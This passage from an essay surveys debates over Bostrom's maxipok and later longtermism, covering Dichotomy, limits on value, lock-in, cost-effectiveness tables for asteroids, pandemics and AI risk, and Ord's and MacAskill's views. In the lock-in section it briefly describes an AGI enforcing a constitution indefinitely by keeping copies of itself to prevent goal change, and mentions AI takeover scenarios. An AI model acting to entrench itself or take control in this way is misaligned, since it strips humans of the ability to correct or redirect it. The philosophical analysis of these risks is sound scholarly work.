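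But some selfish wishes don't fade either. A person might want to live as long as possible, or to collect galaxies. Many people might each want to be the richest person alive, and their competition would use up any amount of wealth. Even people who spend their fortunes on moral aims may have the wrong aims, and could fill the universe with temples to their god. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it for fear of changing their mind.

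One reader suggests that people who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, would pool their evidence and come to agree. This is plausible if they reason well and trust one another, but sharing information would not give people who simply want to help chickens and people who simply want to help cows a reason to agree. People who agreed could also all be wrong. People may well converge on a good society in some futures, perhaps many, but Dichotomy requires this in nearly all the futures in which humanity avoids catastrophe.

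### Is a nearly perfect future easy to reach?

A second defence of Dichotomy is that value has an upper limit, low enough that most surviving civilizations would come close to it but high enough that the world is not near it already. Both conditions hold if, for example, the value of n good lives is n/(n + K), with K at a trillion. The 8 billion people now alive would bring us to about 0.8 per cent of the limit, 10¹⁴ lives to 99 per cent, and 10¹⁶ lives to 99.99 per cent, so almost any long and happy future would be about as good as any other.

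Many people find something like this intuitive. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people alive at any one time, with freedom, peace, scientific progress and very little suffering. Hardly anyone would trade it for a 0.1 per cent chance of something better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction.

This defence faces the difficulties that any limit on value faces, and it also has trouble with very bad futures. Suppose the whole solar system is going to fill with beings in excruciating pain. We could build a technology that will probably make this hell ten times as large but might bring civilization to a painless end instead. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, we should build it only if the chance of the painless end is above 90 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi find this fairly plausible, though their text swaps the two probabilities.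 It suggests that there is no limit to how bad a future can be, even if there is a limit to how good it can be.

If so, bad futures could range from slightly bad to horrific rather than cluster, and making a horrific one less bad could be the best thing we do. Survival itself might be bad in expectation. There are about 10²² star systems within reach. If a utopia in one of them is already close to the upper limit, a hell that used all of them could be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. Anyone who gave that hell more than one chance in 10²² would have to conclude that humanity should not survive. People may have adopted a limit on value to escape fanaticism, but this brings it back on the negative side.

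The reader who argued for convergence also doubts that vast numbers of people could have lives worse than death, because those people could end their lives. The reader allows for one exception, in which someone creates suffering to threaten altruists. Digital minds could be another, since one that belongs to someone else may be unable to switch itself off.

### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

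The third defence relies on what MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium", which is whatever produces the most value from a given quantity of resources. If the best kind of experience is thousands of times better than anything else we could make with the same energy, then a civilization that fills the universe with valorium creates an enormously good future, and any other use of those resources creates almost no value by comparison. This defence requires neither convergence nor a limit on value.

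To test this, they consider how people are likely to use resources in the future, excluding uses that do harm and uses nearly as efficient as the best. They claim that the remaining uses produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value per unit of resources as the best uses. The fact that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless isn't enough to support this claim, because people can deliberately produce rare arrangements. General Motors makes working cars, for example, even though almost no possible arrangements of matter are working cars.

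The evidence is mixed and comes mostly from human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky wrote that for a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy, one could give up ten years of life. If the bliss lasted five seconds, this claim, taken literally, would make it about 60 million times as good as ordinary life. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

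On the other hand, our sensations of light, sound and weight grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, roughly with its logarithm, and there is some sign that pleasure does the same. People's choices also count somewhat against the claim. Suppose you could have either ten years as good as the best moments of your life, or three days of the best experience possible followed by no net happiness or misery for the rest of the ten years. Three days is about a thousandth of ten years, so someone who prefers the first option presumably doesn't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than their own best moments. But we did not evolve for happiness, and may be unable to imagine how good experience could be.

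MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems sensible when the evidence is a few surveys and the testimony of two writers. Even if the claim is true, it does little to support concentrating on survival. A free and happy civilization that never made valorium would have lost more than 99.9 per cent of its potential value, so it would count as a flawed realization. Following maxipok would then mean influencing what our descendants care about, which MacAskill and Assadi recommend on other grounds.

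### Divided resources and divided opinions

The possibility that different groups will control different parts of the universe weakens both the first and third defences. Suppose that those who put resources to the best use control 30 per cent of the stars and everyone else produces almost nothing of value. The future is then worth 30 out of 100. Increasing their share to 31 per cent would do as much good as reducing existential risk by about three percentage points, even though it would not be a drastic change in humanity's prospects.

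The same reader replies that a division among very many groups might support Dichotomy. If a thousand groups of equal size each had an independent 30 per cent chance of using their resources well, the share of resources used well would be between 27 and 33 per cent about 95 times in 100, so surviving futures would be almost equally good. But if we could raise each group's chance to 31 per cent, that range would rise by about one percentage point, and Dichotomy would be false. The groups would also probably not be independent, since they would all descend from the same civilization and might share its mistakes.

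Uncertainty about Dichotomy causes a further problem. If we also take seriously some views on which futures vary by degrees, our overall estimate will include many futures of middling value. Even someone who is 90 per cent confident in Dichotomy should give a trajectory change about a tenth of the value it would have if Dichotomy were false. That may still be a lot, given how hard it is to reduce existential risk.

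A defender of maxipok could answer that the stakes are much higher if Dichotomy is true, so we should act as if it were. This is most plausible for the third defence, because on some ways of comparing moral theories, a theory on which valorium is vastly better than everything else also makes the best futures vastly more valuable. But MacAskill and Assadi point out that the same reasoning favours ever more extreme theories. If each theory makes valorium a hundred times better than the one before, and we consider it only ten times less likely, then each adds ten times as much to the expected value as the last, and the sum has no limit, as in the St Petersburg gamble. Defending maxipok in this way therefore requires accepting fanaticism about moral theories.

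### How long would a lock-in last?

Even if Dichotomy is false, maxipok might still be a good guide if nothing except a catastrophe has lasting effects. On this view, the effects of laws, wars and dictatorships fade over millions of years, while extinction is permanent. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes this as one of the most common objections to trying to improve futures in which humanity survives. The paper comes from Forethought, the research organization that also published MacAskill and Assadi's paper.

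MacAskill and Assadi note that the washing-out argument would support a narrower rule than maxipok: maximize the chance that civilization of human origin survives. If artificial intelligence killed everyone and then ran the world, such a civilization would still exist, so the rule would give us no reason to prevent this outcome. Anyone who uses the argument to defend maxipok has to explain why a bad AI takeover or a world dictatorship would last when milder changes would not.

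The main alternative to washing out is lock-in, where civilization enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, and they describe two ways it might happen. First, artificial general intelligence (AGI) could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Human rulers die and their successors change their minds, but an AI system could store exact copies of itself in many places and later compare itself with them to check that its goals had not changed.

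The second is the division of space. Stars are so far apart that whoever holds a star system might defend it successfully against a much richer attacker, for example with clouds of dust or by threatening to destroy what the attacker wants. The first settlers, and their values, might then stay in control forever. Earlier events could determine who those settlers are. A dictator who gained power for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, then acquire AGI during those twenty and make their rule permanent.

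The reader who defended convergence also has doubts about lock-in. An AGI with fixed goals would keep learning, and what it learned might change how it understood the concepts used to state those goals. Rational agents also sometimes have reasons to act at random, and over a long enough time a random act might end the lock-in.

Small chances of escape make a large difference over such periods, just as small risks of extinction do. Suppose a world government has a one-in-a-million chance of losing power each century. It will then last on average for about a tenth of the billion years that Earth remains habitable. If a free society replaces it, the government lowers the value of the future by about 0.5 per cent instead of 5 per cent. The trajectory impact in MacAskill and Assadi's example shrinks from −0.05 to −0.005. This loss is smaller than the gain of 0.01 from preventing extinction, so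 the world government becomes the better choice.

So their example requires a government even more durable than this one, which is a lot to assume about any institution. But this doesn't help the case for maxipok much, because a dictatorship that eventually ends is also not an existential catastrophe on definitions that require the loss to be permanent. If lock-in is unlikely, then, maxipok reduces to something close to preventing extinction. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill says he is not very confident that lock-in will happen, but thinks it is likely enough to make trying to influence it very valuable.

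### How much room is there for improvement?

If we survive but achieve only a small part of what is possible, improving the future could be a much larger opportunity than protecting it. In *Better Futures*, an essay series written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) treats the value of the future as the product of S, the chance that we survive this century, and F, the value of the future if we survive, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* counts any near-term lock-in to a future of almost no value as failing to survive, even if people are still alive.

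MacAskill thinks S is above 80 per cent and F is below 10 per cent. If they were exactly 80 and 10 per cent, making survival certain would add 0.2 × 10 = 2 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 90 = 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would be as good as removing all existential risk this century.

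In general the ratio is

S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F)

which is greater than 1 whenever S is greater than F. With S at 95 per cent and F at 5 per cent, it is 361. With 99 and 1 per cent, it is nearly 10,000. A lower estimate of existential risk therefore makes improving the future look more important by comparison.

The case depends heavily on whether F could be as low as 10 per cent even in a world of peace and plenty. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a single moral mistake could ruin most of the value of a society in which nearly everyone gets what they want. Such a society might treat digital minds as property, or fill the stars with blissful machines when what matters is friendship and knowledge. It might be far too small, or give the resources of space to whoever arrives first. If value is the product of many factors, a society could also lose most of it by doing only fairly well on each.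 A score of 75 per cent on each of eight factors gives 0.75⁸, or about 10 per cent.

Past societies that accepted slavery often did not see it as a moral catastrophe, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think our treatment of farm animals may be a similar failure. These cases are good evidence that people can overlook serious wrongs, but they don't show that the factors multiply. Someone who thinks a good human life keeps its full value even if the society mistreats digital minds would add up the good and the bad separately, and might reach a much higher figure for F.

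MacAskill and Moorhouse measure value by gambles, so a future is worth 10 per cent of the best one if it is as good as a 10 per cent chance of the best one and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. If the future we can expect after surviving is worth only 10 per cent, then an 11 per cent chance of the best future and an 89 per cent chance of extinction would be better than surviving for certain. Many people will resist this conclusion. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that hoping for such a gamble does not mean it would be right to take it, but anyone who finds even the hope absurd has a reason to think F is higher.

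MacAskill claims only that improving the future is "in the same ballpark of priority" as surviving. He expects it to be more neglected, because almost everyone already wants to avoid a catastrophe in their own lifetime. But it is probably harder to make progress on, which he calls the strongest argument against his position. By his own numbers, the two would be equally good uses of a donation if it were 36 times as easy to close a given share of the survival gap as the same share of the flourishing gap.

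He recommends aiming for "viatopia" rather than any particular utopia. Viatopia is a state from which society can steer itself towards the best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. Existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful reflection. Viatopia is very close to the state Bostrom wanted humanity to reach when he argued for keeping our options open, and to the trustworthy civilization he described to Beckstead. The two philosophers disagree much less about what to aim for than about whether the chance of avoiding catastrophe is a good measure of progress towards it.

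### Can a rule of thumb be false?

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked with Ord on existential hope, criticizes MacAskill and Assadi's paper for discussing whether maxipok is false, since a heuristic can't be true or false (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*). He says we should instead ask how often maxipok gives good answers and whether people would do better with another heuristic. He thinks "strong maxipok" can be false, because it is the claim that nearly everyone trying to do the most good impartially should adopt maxipok as a guiding principle.

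This is fair to Bostrom's wording, and it greatly weakens the world-government example, because a rule of thumb can still be useful if it gives the wrong answer in one case. But Cotton-Barratt accepts that Bostrom sometimes writes as if he supported the strong version, and that other people have used it. Cotton-Barratt himself rejects it, even though he roughly accepts Dichotomy, because other heuristics may work better in practice.

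He also thinks a weaker form of Dichotomy might be enough. Most things that could become locked in, and that would predictably keep us from the best outcomes, may leave us with less than 10 per cent of the value we could otherwise have had. They would then be existential catastrophes themselves, so following maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. He allows for exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilization that uses it well and one that doesn't.

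Suppose that nine out of ten possible lock-ins would each destroy 90 per cent of the future's value, that the tenth would destroy 50 per cent, and that all ten are equally likely and equally easy to prevent. The nine would account for 94 per cent of the expected loss, so someone who followed maxipok would miss very little. If only half of the lock-ins were so severe and the rest destroyed 50 per cent, the share would fall to 64 per cent. Cotton-Barratt finds the weaker claim intuitive but gives no evidence for the proportion, and it is hard to see where evidence would come from. The claim also fits poorly with MacAskill's low estimate of F. If we are already heading for a future worth only 10 per cent of the best one, a lock-in that made it slightly worse would destroy little of the value we can expect, even though it left us with less than 10 per cent of what was possible.

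Cotton-Barratt also objects that showing better actions exist doesn't provide guidance on how to find them, which he would want before giving up maxipok. In *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their paper, MacAskill and Assadi suggest that longtermists (people who give priority to the long-term future) should work on "grand challenges". These are events where our decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 per cent. They include the design of a global government, the legal rights of digital minds and the division of space. MacAskill and Assadi stress that none of this makes reducing existential risk any less valuable in absolute terms.

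The list is useful, but the threshold is hard to apply. We would need to estimate how much a space treaty might affect the next billion years, and anything that changed existential risk by about a tenth of a percentage point would also qualify. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) accepts that the whole case "stands or falls" with the concrete actions people can take, and describes its own proposals as not yet deeply vetted. Researchers have spent much longer looking for ways to prevent pandemics and nuclear war, so a donor who wants to act now has better-tested options under maxipok.

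Another reader of the paper argues that maxipok is also easier to coordinate on. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on how to decide. The reader worries that people who give up maxipok will be tempted to impose their own vision by some decisive act.

This is a good reason for governments to start by preventing extinction, which nearly everyone wants to avoid. It is a weaker reason to prefer maxipok, because maxipok also requires avoiding flawed realizations, and rival powers would disagree about which futures are flawed. Some of MacAskill and Assadi's proposals require less agreement, such as making major treaties expire unless countries renew them and temporarily banning claims to resources in space. Governments that disagreed about the best future could still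 support both measures, because without them each government would risk living permanently with a rival's choices.

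## How did the argument enter longtermism, and where did later longtermists depart from it?

MacAskill argued against maxipok from within longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Bostrom's 2013 paper is one of the main sources of longtermism, although the word did not exist when he wrote it. Over the next nine years, a small group of philosophers, most of them at Oxford, kept his premise that the future could be vast but changed much of what he had concluded from it.

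### From existential risk to the whole future

In May 2013, the month he published his objection to maxipok, Beckstead also completed his doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013). It quotes maxipok and splits Bostrom's position into the claim that shaping the far future is overwhelmingly important and the claim that reducing existential risk is the best way to do it. Beckstead defends only the first. His main thesis is that what matters most, from a global perspective, is doing what is best for the general course our descendants follow over millions, billions and trillions of years. An undated outline of the dissertation, *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, had made reducing existential risk the top priority, so he seems to have broadened his view as he wrote. He also took up moral questions that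 Bostrom had set aside, with one chapter against the view that extra people count for less, another against the view that further flourishing adds less and less value, and two on tiny probabilities and infinite value. He claimed only that his thesis could well be true and that most thoughtful people give it too little credence.

### The price of a year of life

For biological dangers, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, supplied the estimate of cost that Bostrom's paper lacked. Their $250 billion programme, which Thorstad later recalculated, would bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimal international standards and keep them there for a century. The World Bank had suggested that such standards would prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that they would remove only 1 per cent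 of the extinction risk, because anyone who wanted to kill everybody would design a disease to defeat medical defences. The cost of each year of life saved is then

C/(N × L × R)

where C is the cost of the programme, N is the expected number of such catastrophes in a century, L is the number of years of life that one would destroy, and R is the share of the risk that the programme removes.

For L, they assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted. This gives 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life, which they rounded to 10¹⁶. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ counts lives of a century each, so his smallest future is a hundred times larger than theirs. With his figure, every price they calculated would be a hundred times lower.

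They estimated N in three ways:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of catastrophe in a century | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|
| Survey at the 2008 Oxford conference | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 |
| Accidents and misuse in research on dangerous viruses | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 | $31 to $1,600 |
| Extrapolation from past attacks and wars | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 7,000 | $18 to $50 |

The extrapolation relies on a regularity in the death tolls of terrorist attacks with biological and chemical weapons. The share of attacks that kill at least a given number of people varies roughly inversely with the square root of that number. If this pattern held for even the largest death tolls, about 14 attacks in a million would kill more than 5 billion people. Assuming one attack a year and a one-in-ten chance that such a loss would end in extinction, the annual risk is 1.4 in a million. Nearly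 all real attacks have killed a handful of people or nobody, so the calculation goes far beyond the evidence. The estimate from virus research also relies on a guess, that a pandemic which began in a laboratory would have a one-in-10,000 chance of becoming an existential catastrophe. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call this figure somewhat arbitrary.

Even at their highest price, $1,600, the programme is more than a hundred times more cost-effective than it is against smaller biological disasters. But this result depends on Bostrom's assumption that a life counts equally whenever someone lives it. If we discount future benefits by 1 per cent a year, the two lower risk estimates give prices between $110,000 and $9.7 million, and ordinary health care in rich countries is better value. Thorstad's corrections for other dangers also raise the undiscounted prices.

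Their advice was much milder than Bostrom's. They wanted more research before anyone committed large sums, and more spending on the worst cases, but they denied that we should abandon other health programmes for the sake of future lives.

### A name for the wider view

For several years people who shared Beckstead's broader view had no good name for it. MacAskill recalls that the usual phrase was something like "people interested in x-risk reduction", which he thought clumsy and misleading. Many readers take existential risk to mean only extinction. Someone may want to prevent extinction purely for the sake of people now alive, or care about the distant future but prefer to improve it in other ways. Ord and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith began looking for a better term while Ord was writing a book on existential risk, and MacAskill proposed "longtermism" in October 2017.

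He first defined longtermism as the view that the value of what we do today depends more on its effects in the very distant future than on anything else. He later renamed this claim "strong longtermism" and used "longtermism" for the weaker view that the long-term future is one key priority. He made the change partly because he guessed that most people would find the weaker claim attractive, while even supporters of the stronger one admitted that it was unintuitive. He also pointed out that environmentalists do not have to claim that the environment always matters most.

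### Strong longtermism as a claim about value and duty

In September 2019, Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* set out the stronger view as two theses. The first, about value, is that in a wide class of decisions, the option with the best overall prospects is among the fairly small set of options with the best prospects for the very long run. The second, about duty, is that the option we ought to choose is also in that set. In such decisions, we could at first ignore everything that happens in the next hundred or even thousand years, and use short-run effects mainly to break ties.

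In the same paper they quoted Bostrom's passage on 10¹⁶ lives and sympathized with the case for preventing extinction. But they called the claim that extinction would be astronomically bad "relatively fragile". Someone can reject it by holding a person-affecting view, by giving extra weight to suffering, or by doubting that the average future life will be good. They therefore looked for ways to improve futures in which humanity survives, such as slowing climate change or influencing the design of a future world government. They also reopened the question of speeding up progress, which Bostrom had thought trivial compared with safety. If the last year of civilization would contain vastly more value than this one, reaching that level a year early might add a great deal of value, provided that civilization did not also end a year early. They dropped this example when they revised the paper.

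In the revision, Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, narrow the thesis about value to the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends its money or how someone chooses a career. In those decisions, every option that is nearly the best overall

- is nearly the best for the far future, which begins roughly a century from now; and
- does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

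Both parts follow if we can do many times more good for the far future than for the near future. Suppose we can do 100 units of good for the far future without harming anyone now, but at most 1 unit for the near future. An option that achieves 90 per cent of the best possible result must do at least 90 units of good. At most 1 of those can come in the near future, so at least 89 must come later. The reasoning does not depend on catastrophe, since the 100 units might come from preventing extinction or from any other lasting change.

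Greaves and MacAskill use the size of the stakes to move from a claim about value to a claim about duty. They argue that if one option is vastly better than the alternatives, violates nobody's rights and requires only a modest sacrifice, we ought to choose it, or something nearly as good, on almost any plausible moral theory. Bostrom had limited his claim to people acting from impersonal concern for humankind, and to theories that judge acts by adding up their results. Greaves and MacAskill extend theirs to people who believe in promises, rights and special ties, as long as none of these is at stake in the decision.

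### What a hundred dollars buys

Whether far-future benefits are so much larger is a question of fact. Greaves and MacAskill compare several projects with insecticide-treated mosquito nets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Their main estimate of the expected number of future people, 10²⁴, allows for space settlement and digital minds. Their low estimate is 10¹⁸. Their restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, assumes that 10 billion people live on Earth in each century for a million years and rules out anything larger.

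| Lives saved or added per $100 | Main estimate | Low estimate | Restricted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Asteroid detection up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing risks from AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The asteroid figures come from the Spaceguard Survey, a NASA project that had cost $71 million by 2012. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across would have a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction if it hit the Earth, and that early warning would cut that chance by a twentieth. They conclude that each $100 lowered the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Multiplying that reduction by 10²⁴ future people gives 500 million lives per $100.

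Thorstad says they estimate that early asteroid detection costs just fourteen cents per life saved. He apparently got this figure by mistake, by dividing the survey's $71 million cost by 500 million lives. But 500 million is their main estimate of the lives saved per $100, which is five million lives per dollar. Their low estimate is much closer to Thorstad's figure, at 20 cents per life. On the restricted estimate, saving a life costs $2,000, about half as much as with bednets.

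In the restricted column, only the work on AI beats bednets by a wide margin. The first asteroid survey has already been funded, and the search for the remaining large asteroids is poor value because the chance that one will hit us in the next hundred years is only about 1 in 150 million. The AI figure assumes that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1 per cent, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1 per cent of those catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for estimates of this kind. Even if the figure were 4,000 times too high, the work would still match bednets. But a reader who doubts both that the future will be enormous and that the AI estimate is sound has little reason to accept the thesis.

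The thesis about duty has a further weakness, because many non-consequentialists deny that we may add up small claims from many individuals. On the figures above, $4,000 spent on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. If a donor chooses that over bednets, a child who would have lived dies, while each possible future person gains one chance in 25 billion of having a good life. The child's claim is far stronger than any one of theirs, and is outweighed only if we may add trillions of tiny claims together.

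### Ord's one in six

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) presented existential risk to a general audience. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, which falls within the range Bostrom had reported. He attributes most of this risk to AI that is not aligned with human aims (one in ten) and engineered pandemics (one in thirty). Nuclear war and climate change each contribute about one in a thousand. Ord presents these numbers as judgements and warns that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low.

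Even that warning may be optimistic. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is about 700 times higher than the 1 in 22,000 that Greaves and MacAskill use for all pandemics, which they derived from the two methods in Millett and Snyder-Beattie that gave lower estimates. Most of the gap arises because those methods rely on past accidents, attacks and wars, while Ord tries to allow for biotechnology becoming cheaper and more powerful. Millett and Snyder-Beattie agreed that historical data leave out this main source of future danger, but expected any estimate of it to be far more contentious.

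If Ord is roughly right, the argument hardly needs very small probabilities. A one-in-six chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 1.3 billion expected deaths, before we count anyone in the future. He uses this to widen the moral case, and offers five separate reasons for concern:

- **The present.** A catastrophe could kill or ruin everyone now alive.
- **The future.** It would take away everything our descendants might have become.
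- **The past.** Earlier generations built what we have, and since we cannot repay them, we can honour the debt only by passing their work on.
- **Character.** A civilization that gambles with its own survival lacks prudence and patience, as a reckless person does.
- **The cosmos.** If there is no other intelligent life, the universe might lose the only beings who can understand it or act for moral reasons.

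Bostrom had mentioned duties to our ancestors and loyalty to a shared human project, but late in his paper, after the arithmetic. Ord gives such reasons equal standing with the value of future lives. This lets many more people accept his conclusion that protecting humanity's future is the defining challenge of our time, but it also makes the conclusion harder to measure, because nobody has shown how to compare a duty to ancestors with lives saved. As a modest first step, Ord suggested that humanity spend more on protecting its future than it spends on ice cream.

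### MacAskill and the values of the future

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues for the weaker form of longtermism and gives changes in values about as much attention as survival. He says that survival gives us more future life, while trajectory changes, such as improvements in values, make that life better. He judges a trajectory change by its significance (how much better it makes the world while it lasts), its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (how much it depended on our actions). Multiplying the three gives its long-term value.

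Suppose a reform makes the world one unit better in each of the next 10,000 years. Its supporters added only 50 units if the same reform would have come 50 years later anyway, but all 10,000 if it would never have come without them. The value of moral campaigning depends heavily on whether others would have corrected the mistake eventually.

MacAskill's main example is the abolition of slavery. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown has argued that abolition was not inevitable, because a moral movement turned people against slavery while it was still hugely profitable. This is strong evidence that economic forces alone did not end slavery when it ended. But to credit the abolitionists with the larger sum, we would need to believe that slavery would otherwise have lasted indefinitely, and Brown's argument is weaker evidence for that, because a different movement might have succeeded a century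 later.

Before 2022, Beckstead's dissertation had already suggested that teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might improve the whole future by some fraction. MacAskill made this idea central because he does not expect values to improve by default and thinks society has not yet settled into a stable state. He is also more cautious than Bostrom about how to act. Because we are so uncertain, he recommends doing things that look good on many views, keeping options open, learning more and avoiding harm.

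### Bostrom and the later view compared

| | Bostrom in 2013 | Later longtermists |
|---|---|---|
| What to improve | The chance of avoiding existential catastrophe | Anything that makes the far future better and lasts, including values and institutions |
| Strength of the claim | A dominant consideration for impartial altruists | From "a key priority" (MacAskill) to the most important feature of our most important decisions (Greaves and MacAskill) |
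| Moral theories | Something close to the total view for the calculation, with other reasons in support | Many theories, including ones that recognize rights and duties to the past |
| Probabilities | A risk of 10 to 20 per cent this century, but an argument that needs only cuts of 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻²⁰ | A risk of one in six (Ord); a cut of 10⁻⁵ for $1 billion (Greaves and MacAskill) |
| What to do | Follow maxipok, and start by funding research on the risks | Reduce risks, improve values and institutions, do research, or save money for later |

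Among later longtermists, Greaves and MacAskill make a stronger claim than Bostrom about duty but a weaker one about which projects to choose. Bostrom's scheme already covers permanent rule by a dictator, so the disagreement about aims is over lasting losses that are too small to count as drastic.

The claim to need fewer moral assumptions deserves some scepticism. MacAskill and Assadi likewise write in *Beyond Existential Risk* that strong longtermism does not require the total view or utilitarianism. Focusing on the quality of surviving futures instead of on extinction does help with people who see no value in creating happy lives, since in those futures a large population will exist whatever we do. But almost any policy that changes the far future also changes who meets whom, and so who is born. If a better constitution leads to different people living in the year 3000, it makes none of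 them better off, because without it they would not have existed. On a strict person-affecting view, improving the far future in this way is worth no more than creating happy people. The argument works only for people who care how well future generations live, no matter who is born.

The argument may similarly still depend on tiny probabilities, even though a 10⁻⁵ cut in risk is far easier to take seriously than one of 10⁻²⁰. The main estimate of 10²⁴ future people could come entirely from a one-in-a-trillion chance that humanity fills the Milky Way with 10³⁶ lives. Multiplying that chance by the 10⁻⁵ cut gives 10⁻¹⁷, which brings back the problem of fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill recognize this danger, and say that their treatment of very small probabilities is the one controversial assumption that may be essential. This is why the restricted estimate matters so much to their case.

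The largest practical change is that a society can wait for better opportunities. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that if no present project is good enough, a society could pay for research to find a better one, or set up a fund that pays out when a good enough one appears. Their opponents then have the difficult task of showing that no such opportunity exists now or will appear later. Saving is less attractive to anyone who shares Ord's estimate, because money set aside for the next century cannot prevent a catastrophe in this one.

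### Influence and resemblance

The documents show direct influence in several places. In his dissertation, Beckstead quotes Bostrom's paper and thanks him for extensive feedback in the early stages. Beckstead had joined Bostrom's institute by July 2013 (Muehlhauser 2013, *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*). MacAskill read every chapter of the dissertation. In 2019, he and Greaves named Bostrom's 2003 article and Beckstead's dissertation as precedents. They said they would go further by considering more kinds of project, more theories of value and choice, and more kinds of decision, and by adding a thesis about duty. They cited Bostrom's 2013 paper on the importance of very small cuts in risk.

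Millett and Snyder-Beattie are less closely linked to Bostrom. The Future of Humanity Institute described both as its researchers, and they cite Bostrom's 2013 paper. But they took their method of counting future lives from Jason Matheny's 2007 article *Reducing the risk of human extinction*, so it is a coincidence that their rounded figure matches Bostrom's 10¹⁶. Ord clearly owes the concept of existential risk to Bostrom, though Bostrom had also relied on Ord's work about flawed risk assessments.

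Other similarities are weaker evidence of Bostrom's influence, because these philosophers shared teachers. Parfit commented on both Bostrom's paper and Beckstead's dissertation, and he supervised Ord's doctorate together with John Broome. Broome also supervised MacAskill and advised Beckstead. Ord, MacAskill and Beckstead may therefore have learned from Parfit or Broome, rather than from Bostrom, to refuse to discount future lives and to treat extinction as far worse than the deaths it involves. The debt to past generations that Ord describes resembles the custodial duty that Bostrom mentions, but the idea is much older than both of them, so this similarity is weak evidence too.

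### After the Future of Humanity Institute

The institute closed in April 2024, nineteen years after Bostrom founded it. Bostrom left Oxford for the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a non-profit. In his 2026 paper on superintelligence, he mainly considers what would be best for people now alive. Ord moved to Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, and MacAskill to Forethought. Greaves directed Oxford's Global Priorities Institute from its founding until 2022 and is a professor of philosophy at the university.

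Several of them returned to the subject in *Essays on longtermism* (2025), which Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and Thorstad, the critic of Bostrom's arithmetic. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord now treats existential risk as one case within a general framework. He draws the value of humanity over time as a curve. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, and the value of an action is the area between the old curve and the new one. Preventing extinction keeps the curve from dropping to zero, but an action that raises it slightly for a very long time could add as much area.

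Greaves has become more careful about how far the standard argument reaches. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney grant the argument's premises and think it supports a minimal version of longtermism, on which work against a few risks is extremely valuable at present in a small range of decisions. The argument does not establish an expansive version, on which there are many ways to improve the far future, these determine the value of our options in nearly every decision, and this will remain true even after society has invested heavily in them. Greaves and Tarsney do not reach a firm view on which version is more plausible. In their 2021 paper, Greaves and MacAskill had already said they were unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of the world's income went to the best long-term projects.

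## Does the argument give governments a reason to act?

Bostrom addresses his argument to altruists, but private donors cannot negotiate arms treaties or regulate dangerous research. In the list of policy implications that accompanies his 2013 paper, he says one can make a moral case that reducing existential risk is "strictly more important than any other global public good". A government might accept this and still hesitate to act, because it answers to current voters and taxpayers.

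### Why existential risk gets so little attention

Safety from extinction is what economists call a public good, because people can benefit without paying for it and one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else. A country that prevents a deadly pandemic protects every other country too, so each country has an incentive to wait for the others to pay. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so it would receive about 4 per cent of the benefit to people now alive even if it paid the whole cost.

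Bostrom points out that the problem is worse here than for most global public goods, because most of the people who would benefit have not been born. Even a world government would capture only a small part of the value. On his Earth-only estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, people now alive are less than a millionth of those who would benefit. He says future people would gladly pay us astronomical sums to try slightly harder, but they have no way of making the offer.

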